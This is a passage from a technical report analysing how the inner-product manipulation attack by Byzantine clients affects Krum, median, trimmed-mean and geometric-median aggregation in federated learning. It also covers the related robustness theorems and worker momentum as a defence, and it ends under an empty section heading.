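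| f | Rule | Byzantine vectors in the output | Factor on v̄ | ε needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Krum | 1 of 1 | −ε | any |
| 11 | Multi-Krum, scored once, m = 14 | 11 of 14 | (3 − 11ε)/14 | above 0.27 |
| 5 | Krum | 1 of 1 | −ε | any |
| 5 | Multi-Krum, rerun each time, m = 12 | 5 of 12 | (7 − 5ε)/12 | above 1.4 |
| 5 | Multi-Krum, scored once, m = 20 | 5 of 20 | (15 − 5ε)/20 | above 3 |

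Multi-Krum is therefore much safer than Krum when attackers are few. Five attackers can reverse the average of 20 vectors only if ε is above 3, and Multi-Krum selects vectors of that length only if S is more than about 19 times ‖g‖². With 11 attackers, Multi-Krum offers little protection. At ε = 0.1 the factor is still positive, about 0.14, but training is far slower than with a plain average, whose factor is 0.516.

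Changing the score slightly does not remove the weakness. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) studies a variant called Multi-Krum\*, which counts n − f − 1 neighbours instead of n − f − 2. Bareilles and colleagues use an equivalent count. The extra neighbour of a Byzantine vector must be honest. When 11 of 25 clients are Byzantine, this lowers the attacker's limit from about 11S to about 7.7S.

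### Bulyan and central values

For each parameter, Bulyan's second stage keeps only the values closest to the median. This removes extreme values, but small reversed values lie near the median.

With n = 25 and f = 5, Bulyan's first stage runs Krum repeatedly to select 15 vectors, and its second stage averages the five values closest to the median for each parameter. By the approximation above, the first stage selects all five Byzantine copies, along with ten honest vectors, if (1 + ε)²‖g‖² is below about S. When noise dominates, each honest value of a parameter is about equally likely to lie above or below the Byzantine value. The median of the 15 values is Byzantine whenever between three and seven of the ten honest values lie below the copies, which has a probability of about 89%. The five values closest to the median are then the five copies, and Bulyan outputs exactly −εv̄ₖ for that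 parameter.

For the other 11% of parameters, the output includes honest values, which on average pull it towards the true gradient. A very small ε may therefore not reverse the whole aggregate, although it would still stop most of the progress.

This calculation has little direct evidence behind it. Xie and colleagues did not attack Bulyan and wrote only that it "potentially shares the same flaws" as Krum. Li and colleagues tested neither Bulyan nor Multi-Krum. The closest experimental support comes from *A Little Is Enough*, whose ALIE attack worked against both Bulyan and Krum. Byzantine clients can supply almost half of the vectors that reach Bulyan's second stage. However, ALIE shifts the honest mean instead of reversing it, so its success does not show how well IPM would work.

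### SpectralKrum

A more recent attempt to repair Krum changes the space in which it measures distances. Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, start from the observation that the combined updates of past rounds tend to lie near a low-dimensional subspace, even when clients hold different data. Their server works as follows:

1. It stores the most recent aggregated updates and discards those of unusual length.
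2. It computes the principal components of the rest, the directions in which they vary most.
3. It projects the new client updates onto these directions and keeps the n − f − 2 updates with the lowest Krum scores there.
4. It drops any update whose component outside the subspace is longer than a threshold derived from past rounds, and averages what remains.

The projection in step 3 could help against IPM because it removes most of the noise but keeps the part of the gradient that resembles recent updates, which lowers the noise-to-signal ratio. Step 4 cannot help, because the component of −εv̄ outside the subspace is exactly ε times as long as that of v̄, so for ε below 1 the reversed vector passes this check more easily than the honest mean. If no update passes, the server keeps the one with the shortest outside component, which again favours a short vector.

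Tripathi and colleagues did not test IPM. The closest attack they tested is sign-flipping, in which a Byzantine client sends −b for an honest update b. If each attacker reverses a different update, the vectors differ from one another and carry the full noise of one client, unlike the identical vectors of IPM with ε = 1. Under the approximation, such a vector lies about 2S + 4‖g‖² from an honest one, further than honest vectors lie from each other. It therefore cannot win Krum's selection, so surviving sign-flipping does not establish resistance to IPM.

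The tests used CIFAR-10 with strongly skewed data and 10 clients per round, two of them Byzantine. Accuracy is the average percentage over all training rounds.

| Rule | No attack | Sign-flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8 | 26.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7 | 50.9 |
| Bulyan | 39.0 | 41.4 |
| SpectralKrum | 44.5 | 49.7 |

Sign-flipping did almost no damage to any of these rules. Bulyan's guarantee did not apply, because it requires 11 clients when two are Byzantine. SpectralKrum did much better than Krum but worse than Multi-Krum, which beat it under five of the six attacks and performed about the same under the sixth. SpectralKrum took about 1,312 milliseconds per round, compared with 8 for Multi-Krum.

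The default settings raise further doubt about these results. They specify a buffer of 50 past updates and 50 principal components, which is more components than the buffer can supply after trimming and centring. Tripathi and colleagues write that the server then uses the coordinate-wise median, but their pseudocode omits this step.

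## How the attack moves the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The attacker only has to push the median of n numbers past zero, and it can do this separately for each parameter, whereas Krum has to select the attacker's whole vector for the attack to succeed.

Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which have a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine clients send −4 and −2. In order, the five values are −4, −2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is −0.1. This value came from an honest client and doesn't depend on how far below −0.1 the Byzantine values are, but it has the opposite sign to the honest mean.

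In IPM, both Byzantine clients send the same value, −0.1ε. With ε = 10 they send −1, and the median is again the honest value −0.1. With ε = 0.1 they send −0.01, which lies between the honest values −0.1 and 0.1 and becomes the median. A long reversed vector therefore moves the median to an extreme honest value, while a short one can become the median itself.

### Long vectors and Theorem 1

Theorem 1 in "Fall of Empires" deals with long vectors and assumes the largest f that the median tolerates, so n = 2f + 1. The median treats each parameter separately, so the proof considers a single parameter, with true gradient gₖ and standard deviation σ among the honest values. The argument below takes gₖ to be positive.

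1. All f Byzantine clients send values below every honest value.
2. The median of the 2f + 1 values is the one in place f + 1, which is the smallest honest value.
3. On average, the smallest of n − f honest values lies at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below gₖ.
4. If gₖ is smaller than that, the expected median is negative.

If gₖ is negative, the attacker sends values above all the honest ones instead. When every parameter meets the condition in step 4, the expected aggregate has a negative inner product with g. Xie and colleagues add that the condition eventually holds because gₖ approaches zero as training converges while the noise remains.

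With 12 Byzantine clients among 25, there are 13 honest values, and step 3 gives a shift of 0.29σ in the worst case. If the noise is Gaussian, the smallest of the 13 values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack can reverse much larger gradients than the theorem suggests.

However, step 3 is not quite right as stated. The smallest of any 13 numbers lies at least s/√12 below their average, where s is their spread. The theorem replaces s with σ, the spread over all possible batches, and the two can differ greatly when the noise is skewed. Suppose an honest value is 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, as might happen for a parameter that responds only to a rare feature. Then gₖ = 0.01 and σ/√12 is about 0.029, so the theorem's condition holds. But honest values are never negative, so with an honest majority the median cannot be negative either. The error is harmless for Gaussian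 noise, because the true shift is far larger than the theorem requires.

The shift also depends strongly on the number of attackers. The table, calculated for this report, assumes 25 clients, Gaussian noise and Byzantine values below all the honest ones.

| Byzantine clients f | Honest value that the median returns | Average shift from gₖ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12th smallest of 24 | 0.05σ |
| 5 | 8th smallest of 20 | 0.31σ |
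| 8 | 5th smallest of 17 | 0.62σ |
| 11 | 2nd smallest of 14 | 1.21σ |
| 12 | smallest of 13 | 1.67σ |

Some shift of this kind is unavoidable. Yin and colleagues prove that when each client has b examples, any method has a constant probability of an error at least of order (f/n)/√b. Since σ shrinks as 1/√b, this error is proportional to the noise and to the share of attackers. Their guarantee for the median also requires f/n to be below one half by some margin and more clients than parameters. An experiment with 25 clients and a neural network is far from meeting those conditions.

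### Short vectors that become the median

The theorem does not cover small ε, where −εv̄ₖ is close to zero. If noise dominates a parameter, the honest values fall on both sides of zero and the Byzantine copies lie among them.

Let h be the number of honest values below the copies. The copies then occupy places h + 1 to h + f in the ordering, and the median of 25 values is in place 13. With f = 12, the median is a Byzantine value whenever h is between 1 and 12, so the attack fails only if all 13 honest values fall on the same side of the copies. If each honest value is equally likely to fall on either side, the attack fails for about one parameter in 4,000. With f = 5, the median is a Byzantine value only if h is between 8 and 12 of the 20 honest values, which happens for about 74% of parameters under the same assumption.

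With 12 attackers, the noise does not have to be larger than the gradient. If gₖ equals σ and the noise is Gaussian, there is about an 89% chance that at least one honest value is negative, which is enough to make the median negative.

The following calculation, made for this text, gives the average effect on the step. Suppose that every honest value rises by a small amount c. Then v̄ₖ rises by c and the Byzantine value falls by εc. The median therefore rises by c if it is an honest value and falls by εc if it is a Byzantine one. If p is the probability that it is Byzantine, the noise is symmetric and gₖ is small compared with σ,

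E[Rₖ] ≈ (1 − p − εp) · gₖ.

The probability p falls as ε grows, because longer vectors more often land outside the middle of the honest values. The next table compares the median's factor on gₖ with the plain average's, using Gaussian noise and 25 clients.

| f | ε | Probability p | Factor for the median | Factor for the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
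| 5 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −1.20 |
| 12 | 0 | above 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.1 | above 0.99 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.97 | 0.04 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.41 | −3.5 | −4.28 |

With 12 attackers, any positive ε reverses the median on average. With five, the median reverses only when ε exceeds about 1.2. A shorter vector only slows training, though by much more than it would with a plain average. Against five attackers who send long vectors, the median is much safer than the average because its factor never falls much below −0.12.

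For large ε, the factors are smaller than one might expect from the shifts in the earlier table. In Theorem 1 the attacker can use the sign of gₖ, whereas IPM uses the sign of v̄ₖ. When noise dominates, these signs disagree for almost half of the parameters, and for those parameters the Byzantine values push the median in the correct direction, so the reversal is modest on average.

A long vector also does damage by making the step larger. With 12 attackers and a very large ε, the median returns the smallest or largest honest value for every parameter, and the squared length of the resulting vector is about 2.4S if the noise is Gaussian and dominates. The noise in the honest mean is only S/13, about 31 times less. The attack then worsens both the middle and last terms of the descent inequality.

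### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Xie and colleagues tested the median with the same network, data and batch size of 50 as in their Krum experiment, but with 12 of the 25 clients Byzantine. All 12 sent −εv̄, with ε set to 10, 0.1, 0 or −10. In the run that opens the paper, the attack starts at epoch 100, after the model has learned a good deal. The paper shows the results as training curves and doesn't include a table of final accuracies.

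| ε | What the Byzantine clients send | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A long reversed vector | Training fails |
| 0.1 | A short reversed vector | Training fails |
| 0 | Zeros | Training stops making progress |
| −10 | A long vector in the honest direction | The median withstands it |

The case ε = 0 is the most informative because a vector of zeros has no direction. Xie and colleagues suggest that such values increase the variance of the training steps. A simpler explanation is the ordering of the values. When noise dominates, zero is the median for nearly every parameter, so the server receives almost no update. A plain average would still keep 52% of the honest step.

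At ε = −10, the Byzantine values lie on the same side of zero as v̄ₖ. They pull the median further in the honest direction, by a factor of about 5 under the same approximation, so this run provides little evidence of how well the median resists a hostile vector.

### Large or small perturbations

To attack the median, Xie and colleagues recommend sending values far beyond the smallest or largest honest value. Later papers often describe IPM as an attack with small perturbations, as Karimireddy and colleagues do, but that description fits the attack on Krum, which rejects long reversed vectors.

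In their own experiment, the median also failed at ε = 0.1, so the attack on it depends less on the size of ε than this advice implies. A short vector is better for an attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses, since it works against both. An attacker who knows that the server uses the median does more damage with a larger ε, and needs one to reverse the step when it controls well under half of the clients. With five of 25 clients, the approximation gives no reversal at ε = 0.1.

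### Trimmed mean

If the f Byzantine values lie below all the honest ones, the trimmed mean drops all of them, but also the f largest honest values. It then averages the n − 2f smallest honest values, so the result is below the mean of all the honest values.

With 25 clients and f = 12, the trimmed mean is the median and fails in the same way. With f = 5, the server averages the 15 smallest of 20 honest values. For Gaussian noise, this average lies about 0.40σ below gₖ, slightly further than the median's 0.31σ. Trimming therefore protects the server from the size of the Byzantine values, but the average still shifts when they are all on one side.

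Against short vectors, the trimmed mean does better than the median when attackers are few. The five copies sit in the middle of the honest values, so trimming almost never removes them, but they make up only five of the 15 values in the average. When noise dominates, the factor on gₖ is about

(10 − 5ε)/15,

or 0.63 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.22 for the median. With 11 attackers this advantage is gone. Only three values survive the trimming, and for about 99% of parameters all three are Byzantine.

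### Geometric median

The geometric median of single numbers is the ordinary median, a fact that *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) uses in a proof. The attack in the five-number example therefore defeats the geometric median too. With many parameters, the geometric median behaves differently from the coordinate-wise median because each vector pulls on the output as a whole, with equal strength.

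The following estimate, made for this text, balances those pulls. It assumes that the honest vectors differ from v̄ in many unrelated directions, all by about the same distance s, which is slightly less than √S. The f Byzantine copies pull the output from v̄ towards −εv̄ with a total strength of f. Once the output has moved a distance t, each honest vector pulls it back along the same line with a strength of t/√(s² + t²). The two sides balance when

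f = (n − f) · t/√(s² + t²), which gives t = f · s/√(n(n − 2f)).

The output crosses zero and reverses if t exceeds the length of v̄. For 25 clients this requires the following noise-to-signal ratios.

| Byzantine clients f | Distance moved, t | S/‖g‖² needed to reverse the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04√S | never |
| 5 | 0.25√S | above 75 |
| 11 | 1.22√S | above 0.70 |
| 12 | 2.31√S | above 0.19 |

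The formula for t does not include the scale ε, because a longer attack vector does not pull harder on the output. The scale only limits how far the reversal can go, since the output stops moving when it reaches −εv̄. With 11 attackers and ε = 0.1, the output reaches that point once the noise-to-signal ratio exceeds about 0.86, and the server then applies the attack vector exactly. With five attackers, the geometric median reverses only if the noise is extreme.

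*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023) points out that the geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the received vectors, so it is a weighted average of them. This limits the output's length but not its direction, because −εv̄ is one of the received vectors.

### Tests on the other rules

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, credit Xie and colleagues with attacking the trimmed mean as well as Krum and the median. Xie and colleagues' "Fall of Empires" analyses and tests the attack only on Krum and the median, so the evidence on other rules, including the trimmed mean, comes from later work.

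Karimireddy and colleagues ran IPM against the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median on CIFAR-10. They trained ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on 25 clients with ε = 0.1 and batches of 32 examples, and noted that such small batches make the attack harder to resist. They made 11 of the clients Byzantine to strengthen IPM. Under the approximations above, all three rules would then return a vector close to −0.1v̄ in noisy rounds. They again published the results as curves, and report that worker momentum, which reduces the noise in what clients send, generally helped every rule and helped most against IPM and ALIE.

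Liu and colleagues report that when clients hold differing data, the coordinate-wise median reaches 51.7% accuracy under IPM on CIFAR-10 and 59.2% on ImageNet-12, a set of larger photographs. The geometric median did slightly better, at 55.4% and 61.3%. Both rules stayed well above the 10% that guessing would score on CIFAR-10. Their table gives no accuracy without an attack for CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy is due to IPM and how much to the differing data. The coordinate-wise median did worse on CIFAR-10 under ALIE (49.2%) than under IPM, though the gap is within the variation between runs.

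### Why label flipping missed the weakness

Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean against attackers before publishing their guarantees, and both rules did well. They divided MNIST among 40 clients and made two of them (5%) Byzantine. These two replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and then computed their gradients honestly from the wrong labels. The model was a logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers.

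| Rule | Byzantine clients | Test accuracy in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 88.0 |
| Plain average | 2 of 40 | 76.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2 of 40 | 87.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 2 of 40 | 86.9 |

Xie and colleagues attribute this success to where the Byzantine values fall. Flipped labels probably produce gradients that are above the honest values for some parameters and below them for others, regardless of the sign of the true gradient. An effective attack puts every Byzantine value on the side opposite to gₖ. They call this explanation "very likely" but did not measure where the gradients fell.

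The test's other settings would have hidden the weakness in any case. Two attackers among 40 clients can shift the median by only about 0.07σ, even with perfectly placed values. σ was also small because each client computed its gradient on all of its 1,500 examples instead of a batch of 32 or 50. Compared with a batch of 50, that divides the noise S by 30. An IPM attack under the same conditions would probably have done little harm to the median either.

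## Why a bound on distance does not fix the direction

A tight enough bound on distance does fix the direction, and IPM works because noise makes the bound too loose. Xie and colleagues contrast bounds on distance with the direction that descent requires, which can make the two seem more separate than they are.

### When the error is longer than the gradient

Suppose that a rule keeps its expected output E[R] within a distance r of the true gradient g. Writing E[R] as g plus an error gives

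⟨g, E[R]⟩ = ‖g‖² + ⟨g, E[R] − g⟩ ≥ ‖g‖² − r‖g‖.

The right-hand side is positive only if r is less than ‖g‖. E[R] lies in a ball of radius r around g. If r < ‖g‖, every vector in the ball has a positive inner product with g. A larger ball also contains vectors whose inner product with g is negative, including −εg for every positive ε up to r/‖g‖ − 1. Every such vector is more than ‖g‖ away from g, so an attacker can reverse the step only by causing an error longer than the gradient.

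If r = 2 and the gradient has length 10, the inner product is at least 80, compared with 100 for a perfect aggregate. At length 2 the lower bound is zero, and at length 1 the ball contains −g. The aggregate is still within distance 2 of g, but that no longer guarantees its direction. This tends to happen during training, because g shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the noise from random batches remains.

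### What Krum's theorem assumes

Blanchard and colleagues take the angle α in their standard, (α, f)-resilience, from this same ball: sin α = r/‖g‖. Krum's theorem therefore does guarantee direction, contrary to the common account that it bounds only distance, but it does so under a condition on the noise:

η²S < ‖g‖², where η² = 2(n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)).

With 25 clients, ‖g‖² must therefore exceed about 127S if 5 are Byzantine and about 3,438S if 11 are.

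1. If Krum selects an honest vector, the proof compares it with the average of its honest neighbours. Two honest vectors have an expected squared distance of 2S. The proof adds this up over all n − f honest clients, any of which Krum might select.
2. If Krum selects a Byzantine vector, that vector's score is no higher than any honest client's score. This limits how far it can be from its honest neighbours.
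3. The honest client's score may itself include distances to Byzantine vectors. But each honest client leaves f + 1 vectors out of its list of neighbours, and at least one of these is honest. Any Byzantine vector on the list is at least as close as that one, so distances between honest vectors bound the whole score.
4. The proof divides the resulting bound by the number of honest neighbours that the selected Byzantine vector must have, for which it uses n − 2f − 2.

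The divisor in the last step is 13 with 5 attackers and 1 with 11. The proof's bound is slightly loose here, since a Byzantine vector has at least n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours. Using that number as the divisor would roughly halve the 3,438.

IPM operates far outside this condition. By the earlier approximation, Krum selects a short reversed vector only when ‖g‖² is below about 11S with 11 attackers, or 1.57S with 5. The attack therefore doesn't refute the theorem. Xie and colleagues overstate their result when they list among their contributions that the attack works "even when the assumptions and theorems presented in these papers are valid". For Krum that is impossible, because the conclusions of Krum's own theorem and the theorem against it contradict each other about the same inner product. A calculation made for this text confirms that the two theorems' conditions cannot both hold, because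 the theorem against Krum requires ‖g‖² to be below (n − f)S/4 and Krum's own theorem requires it to be above 2(n − f)S.

They make a better argument in a later remark, where they object that the noise condition is less likely to hold the better the training goes.

The coordinate-wise median has a simpler condition. With an honest majority, each entry of the median lies between two honest values, so its squared error is at most the larger of theirs, and hence at most the sum of the squared errors of all honest values. Summing over the parameters bounds the expected squared error by (n − f)S. The direction is therefore safe if ‖g‖² is greater than (n − f)S, which is 13S for 25 clients with 12 attackers.

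### How often the condition holds

Blanchard and colleagues suggest larger batches as a way to meet Krum's condition "to a certain extent", but the required batches can be very large. If the noise S equals ‖g‖² when each client uses 50 examples, then with 5 attackers among 25 clients, each client would need about 6,350 examples per round to satisfy the condition. With 11 attackers, each would need about 172,000, more than three times the number of training images in CIFAR-10.

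In *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) checked the conditions during training. They ran ALIE and IPM against the multi-vector form of Krum, the median and Bulyan. Their MNIST network had one hidden layer and trained on batches of 83 examples, and their CIFAR-10 network was convolutional and trained on batches of 50. They tried 88 combinations of settings with five random seeds each, for 440 runs, 400 of them under attack. The table applies the two formulas to their settings.

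| Data | Clients n | Byzantine f | Krum needs ‖g‖² above | Median needs ‖g‖² above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 12 | 551S | 39S |
| MNIST | 51 | 24 | 31,206S | 27S |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 5 | 127S | 20S |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 11 | 3,438S | 14S |

Krum's condition never held in 394 of the 400 attacked runs. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, neither condition held for more than 4 of the 3,000 steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that the noise was often at least ten times too large for every rule they studied.

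These measurements show that the theorem gave almost no protection in practice, but they don't show that Krum must fail whenever the theorem's condition is unmet. The condition is sufficient and, as the proof suggests, far from necessary. In the same experiments, reducing the noise with worker momentum often defended training even though the condition remained unmet.

In an earlier study, *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019) estimated the noise relative to the gradient over the first 100 training steps at different batch sizes. Multi-Krum's condition failed even with 256 examples per batch, the largest size they tried. They also tested the condition for minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the set of n − f vectors with the smallest maximum pairwise distance. That condition held at a batch size of 128 with one Byzantine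 client, but failed even at 256 with five. When 8 of 20 clients sent ALIE vectors, accuracy under minimum-diameter averaging fell from 67% to about 40%.

They give Multi-Krum's limit for 18 clients and 5 attackers as 0.08 and call it a ratio of variance to norm, but the formula yields 0.08 only for the standard deviation divided by the norm, √S/‖g‖. As a noise-to-signal ratio, S/‖g‖², the limit is about 0.007. The measurements also cover only the start of training, when the gradient is usually longest, so the condition would probably have been harder to meet later.

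### Measuring error against the honest spread

Later work separates the quality of a rule from the noise in its inputs. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group H of n − f of them,

‖R − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) Σ ‖vᵢ − v̄‖²,

where v̄ is the mean of the group and the sum runs over its members. The inequality must hold for every possible group because the server does not know which one is honest. The robustness coefficient κ says how many times the average squared spread of the honest vectors the squared error may reach. Unlike Krum's original theorem, this definition makes no assumption about the length of g.

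No rule can bring κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose, for example, that n = 25 and f = 11, and that 14 clients send 0 and 11 send 1. The 14 zeros could be the honest group, and since their spread is zero, the rule must return exactly 0. But the honest group could also be the 11 ones and three of the zeros, which have a mean of 0.79 and an average squared spread of 0.168. The squared error is then 0.617, which is 11/3, or about 3.67, times the average squared spread, and 11/3 is f/(n − 2f) for these values.

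The next table gives the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove, evaluated for 25 clients.

| Rule | κ | f = 5 | f = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8 | 28 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.1 | 87.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6(f/(n − 2f))(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 2.7 | 102.7 |
| Lower limit for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.33 | 3.7 |

A small κ does not guarantee resistance to IPM. With 11 attackers, Krum has the lowest proven κ of the three rules, yet by the earlier approximations a short reversed vector defeats Krum at a lower noise level than is needed to reverse the geometric median. κ limits the worst error any attack can cause, and the proven values may be higher than the true ones.

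The coefficient does show when the direction is safe. If honest clients draw from the same data, the honest mean has expectation g, so E[R] − g is the expected difference between R and v̄. The average squared spread around v̄ has expectation S(n − f − 1)/(n − f), slightly less than S because v̄ moves with the vectors it averages. Therefore

‖E[R] − g‖² ≤ κS(n − f − 1)/(n − f),

and by the ball argument the inner product with g is positive whenever ‖g‖² exceeds the right-hand side. For Krum this gives 7.6S with 5 attackers and 26S with 11. The table compares these limits with the original ones and with the earlier approximation for very small ε.

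| Byzantine clients f | Original theorem: safe above | From κ: safe above | IPM wins selection below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 127S | 7.6S | 1.5S |
| 11 | 3,438S | 26S | 7.7S |

The last two columns refer to the version of Krum that Allouah and colleagues analyse, which discards the f furthest vectors instead of f + 1. For this version, the gap between provable safety and a successful IPM attack is only a factor of three to five. Most of the gap between the original theorem and the attack was therefore due to the proof being loose. A better proof cannot remove the remaining dependence on noise, because the attack succeeds once the noise is high enough.

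### Convergence to a neighbourhood

A rule can violate Xie and colleagues' tolerance condition near a minimum and still train a useful model. The descent inequality shows why. With a learning rate of γ = 1/L it becomes

F(xₜ₊₁) ≤ F(xₜ) − (1/(2L))(‖g‖² − ‖R − g‖²).

The loss falls as long as the error is shorter than the gradient. Far from the minimum, where gradients are long, the model makes progress despite the attack. Closer to the minimum, the attacker can reverse the step, but this pushes the model back towards where the gradient is longer and the attack no longer works.

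For the one-parameter loss F(x) = μx²/2, the gradient is μx, where μ is the curvature. Suppose the attacker can shift the aggregate from this gradient by at most r. At x = r/μ the gradient equals r, so the attacker can cancel it but not reverse it. Closer to the minimum at zero, the attacker can reverse the step, while farther away it can only slow the model's return. With μ = 1 and r = 0.5, the aggregate at x = 0.1 can be −0.4, which moves the model away from the minimum, but at x = 2 it is at least 1.5. With small steps, the model ends up within 0.5 of the minimum, where the excess loss is at most r²/(2μ) = 0.125.

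Theorems that guarantee convergence to a neighbourhood therefore still allow a negative inner product inside it. Allouah and colleagues prove such a result for clients that use all their data in every round, and the size of the neighbourhood depends on how much the clients' data differ. If the clients also have identical data, all honest vectors are identical, the spread is zero and any rule with a finite κ returns the correct gradient, even under IPM.

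The noise determines whether the neighbourhood is small enough to be useful. If ‖g‖² is below the attacker's limit throughout training, the neighbourhood contains every model that training can reach, so the guarantee excludes none of them. The collapse of Krum and the median in the CIFAR-10 experiments appears to be an example of this.

### An error that memoryless rules cannot remove

The neighbourhood also has a minimum size for any rule that uses each round's updates separately. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this for all permutation-invariant methods, whose result stays the same if the clients' names are shuffled separately in each round. Krum, both kinds of median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan are of this type. Let δ = f/n be the share of Byzantine clients. Then for any such method, there is a loss with curvature μ for which the expected excess loss is at least of order δS/μ, however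 long training lasts.

The proof constructs two situations that such a method cannot tell apart. Let q = δ/6.

1. In the first, every client is honest. Each sends μx − √(S/q) with probability q and μx otherwise. The average gradient is μx − √(qS), so the minimum is at x = √(qS)/μ.
2. In the second, honest clients always send μx, and the minimum is at x = 0. The Byzantine clients send as many copies of μx − √(S/q) as chance would have produced in the first situation.

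The server receives the same collection of vectors in both cases, but the correct models differ. Any model it outputs therefore has an excess loss of order qS/μ = δS/(6μ) in at least one case.

With 600 clients, 60 of them Byzantine, and S = μ = 1, about ten clients per round send x − 7.7 and the rest send x. The best model is x = 0.13 if the ten are honest clients with rare examples, and x = 0 if they are attackers. A server that keeps records could tell which, provided the set of Byzantine clients stays fixed, because honest rare gradients would come from different clients each time, while the attackers' would always come from the same 60. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set can change every round, the lower bound applies to every method, including those with a memory.

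The Byzantine vectors in this proof imitate rare, large honest gradients, whereas IPM sends a short or long reversed mean. The theorem therefore shows a limit on memoryless defences in general and does not predict how much damage IPM does. It also requires f, the number of attackers, to be at least 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds. With 11 attackers it covers only five rounds, and 3,000 rounds would require 37 attackers. It does not formally cover the usual experiments with 25 clients.

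Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a lasting error remains, and that it can grow without limit as μ approaches zero. They sometimes describe this result as showing that training diverges, which is a stronger claim than the one they prove.

### How small pushes add up

The factor 1/μ reflects the effect of a small but persistent push. Suppose the attacker shifts the aggregate by a tenth of its typical noise in the same direction every round. Nobody could detect this in one round. But over t rounds the push grows in proportion to t, while independent noise partly cancels and grows only as √t. After 100 rounds the accumulated push is as large as the accumulated noise, and after 10,000 rounds it is ten times as large.

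A constant push c moves the model until the gradient is large enough to balance it. For F(x) = μx²/2, this happens at x = c/μ, so the model drifts further when the loss is flatter. The excess loss at that point is c²/(2μ), so a push whose square is about δS produces an error of the same order as in the theorem.

IPM's push varies because the attacker recomputes −εv̄ each round. Its random part depends on the honest batches and partly cancels over time. Its expected part, −εg, keeps the same direction as long as the gradient does. Worker momentum, a defence that averages each client's vectors over several rounds, is designed to use this difference.

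### Failure without attackers

Distance-based rules can also give the wrong direction when every client is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that on some simple convex problems, plain averaging converges but Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median do not, however many clients take part. These rules fail because skewed noise separates the middle of the honest values from their mean.

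For example, a distribution with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1 has a mean of 1.5 but a median of about 1.26, and this difference remains however many clients there are. If 1.4 is subtracted from every value, the true gradient is +0.1, but with many clients the median is close to −0.14, so the server would step in the wrong direction even with no attacker present.

In one test with 16 clients, one example per batch and unbalanced digit classes, rules based on the median or geometric median reached at most 75% accuracy, which was the combined share of the two most common classes. The trimmed mean was not limited to this accuracy because it kept some gradients from the rarer classes.

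The robustness coefficient κ accounts for the difference. With no Byzantine clients (f = 0), the trimmed mean drops nothing and becomes the plain average, and its κ is zero. Krum's proven κ is still 6 and the geometric median's is 4, so their guarantees allow an error even then. Karimireddy and colleagues had already defined a robust rule more strictly, requiring the error to vanish in this case.

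This failure and IPM both depend on noise, but only this failure requires the noise to be asymmetric. Symmetric noise does not bias the median when all clients are honest, but it can still let an attacker reverse the median's direction. Karimireddy and colleagues think that, without attackers, the median and Krum may be adequate for ordinary image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly Gaussian. They advise caution with small batches, unbalanced data and language tasks.

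## Defence by momentum, variance reduction and clipping

The most direct defence against IPM is to reduce the noise in the honest vectors. Worker momentum does this without larger batches, because each client averages the gradients it has computed over past rounds.

### How momentum reduces the noise

Client i keeps a vector mᵢ, which starts at zero. In every round it computes an ordinary gradient vᵢ, updates

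mᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β)vᵢ,ₜ + βmᵢ,ₜ₋₁,

and sends mᵢ,ₜ to the server in place of the gradient. The coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. A gradient from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ in the result, so at β = 0.9 the newest gradient counts for 10% and one from ten rounds ago for about 3.5%.

Suppose that the true gradient stays at g and every round uses an independent batch. The weights add up to 1, so after many rounds the expectation of mᵢ is g. The noise depends on the squares of the weights:

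S(1 − β)²(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = S(1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = S(1 − β)/(1 + β).

This is S/19 at β = 0.9 and S/199 at β = 0.99, the same reduction that batches 19 or 199 times as large would give. The reduction takes time to build up. At β = 0.99, the noise-to-signal ratio is about 10 times lower after 10 rounds and 92 times lower after 100.

Many implementations leave out the factor 1 − β and compute mᵢ,ₜ = vᵢ,ₜ + βmᵢ,ₜ₋₁. At β = 0.9 this makes the vector ten times as long and raises its noise to about 5.3S. The squared length of the signal grows a hundredfold, so the ratio of noise to squared signal is again 19 times lower. Krum and the medians give the same result for both versions, apart from the length of the step.

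### What this does to the attack

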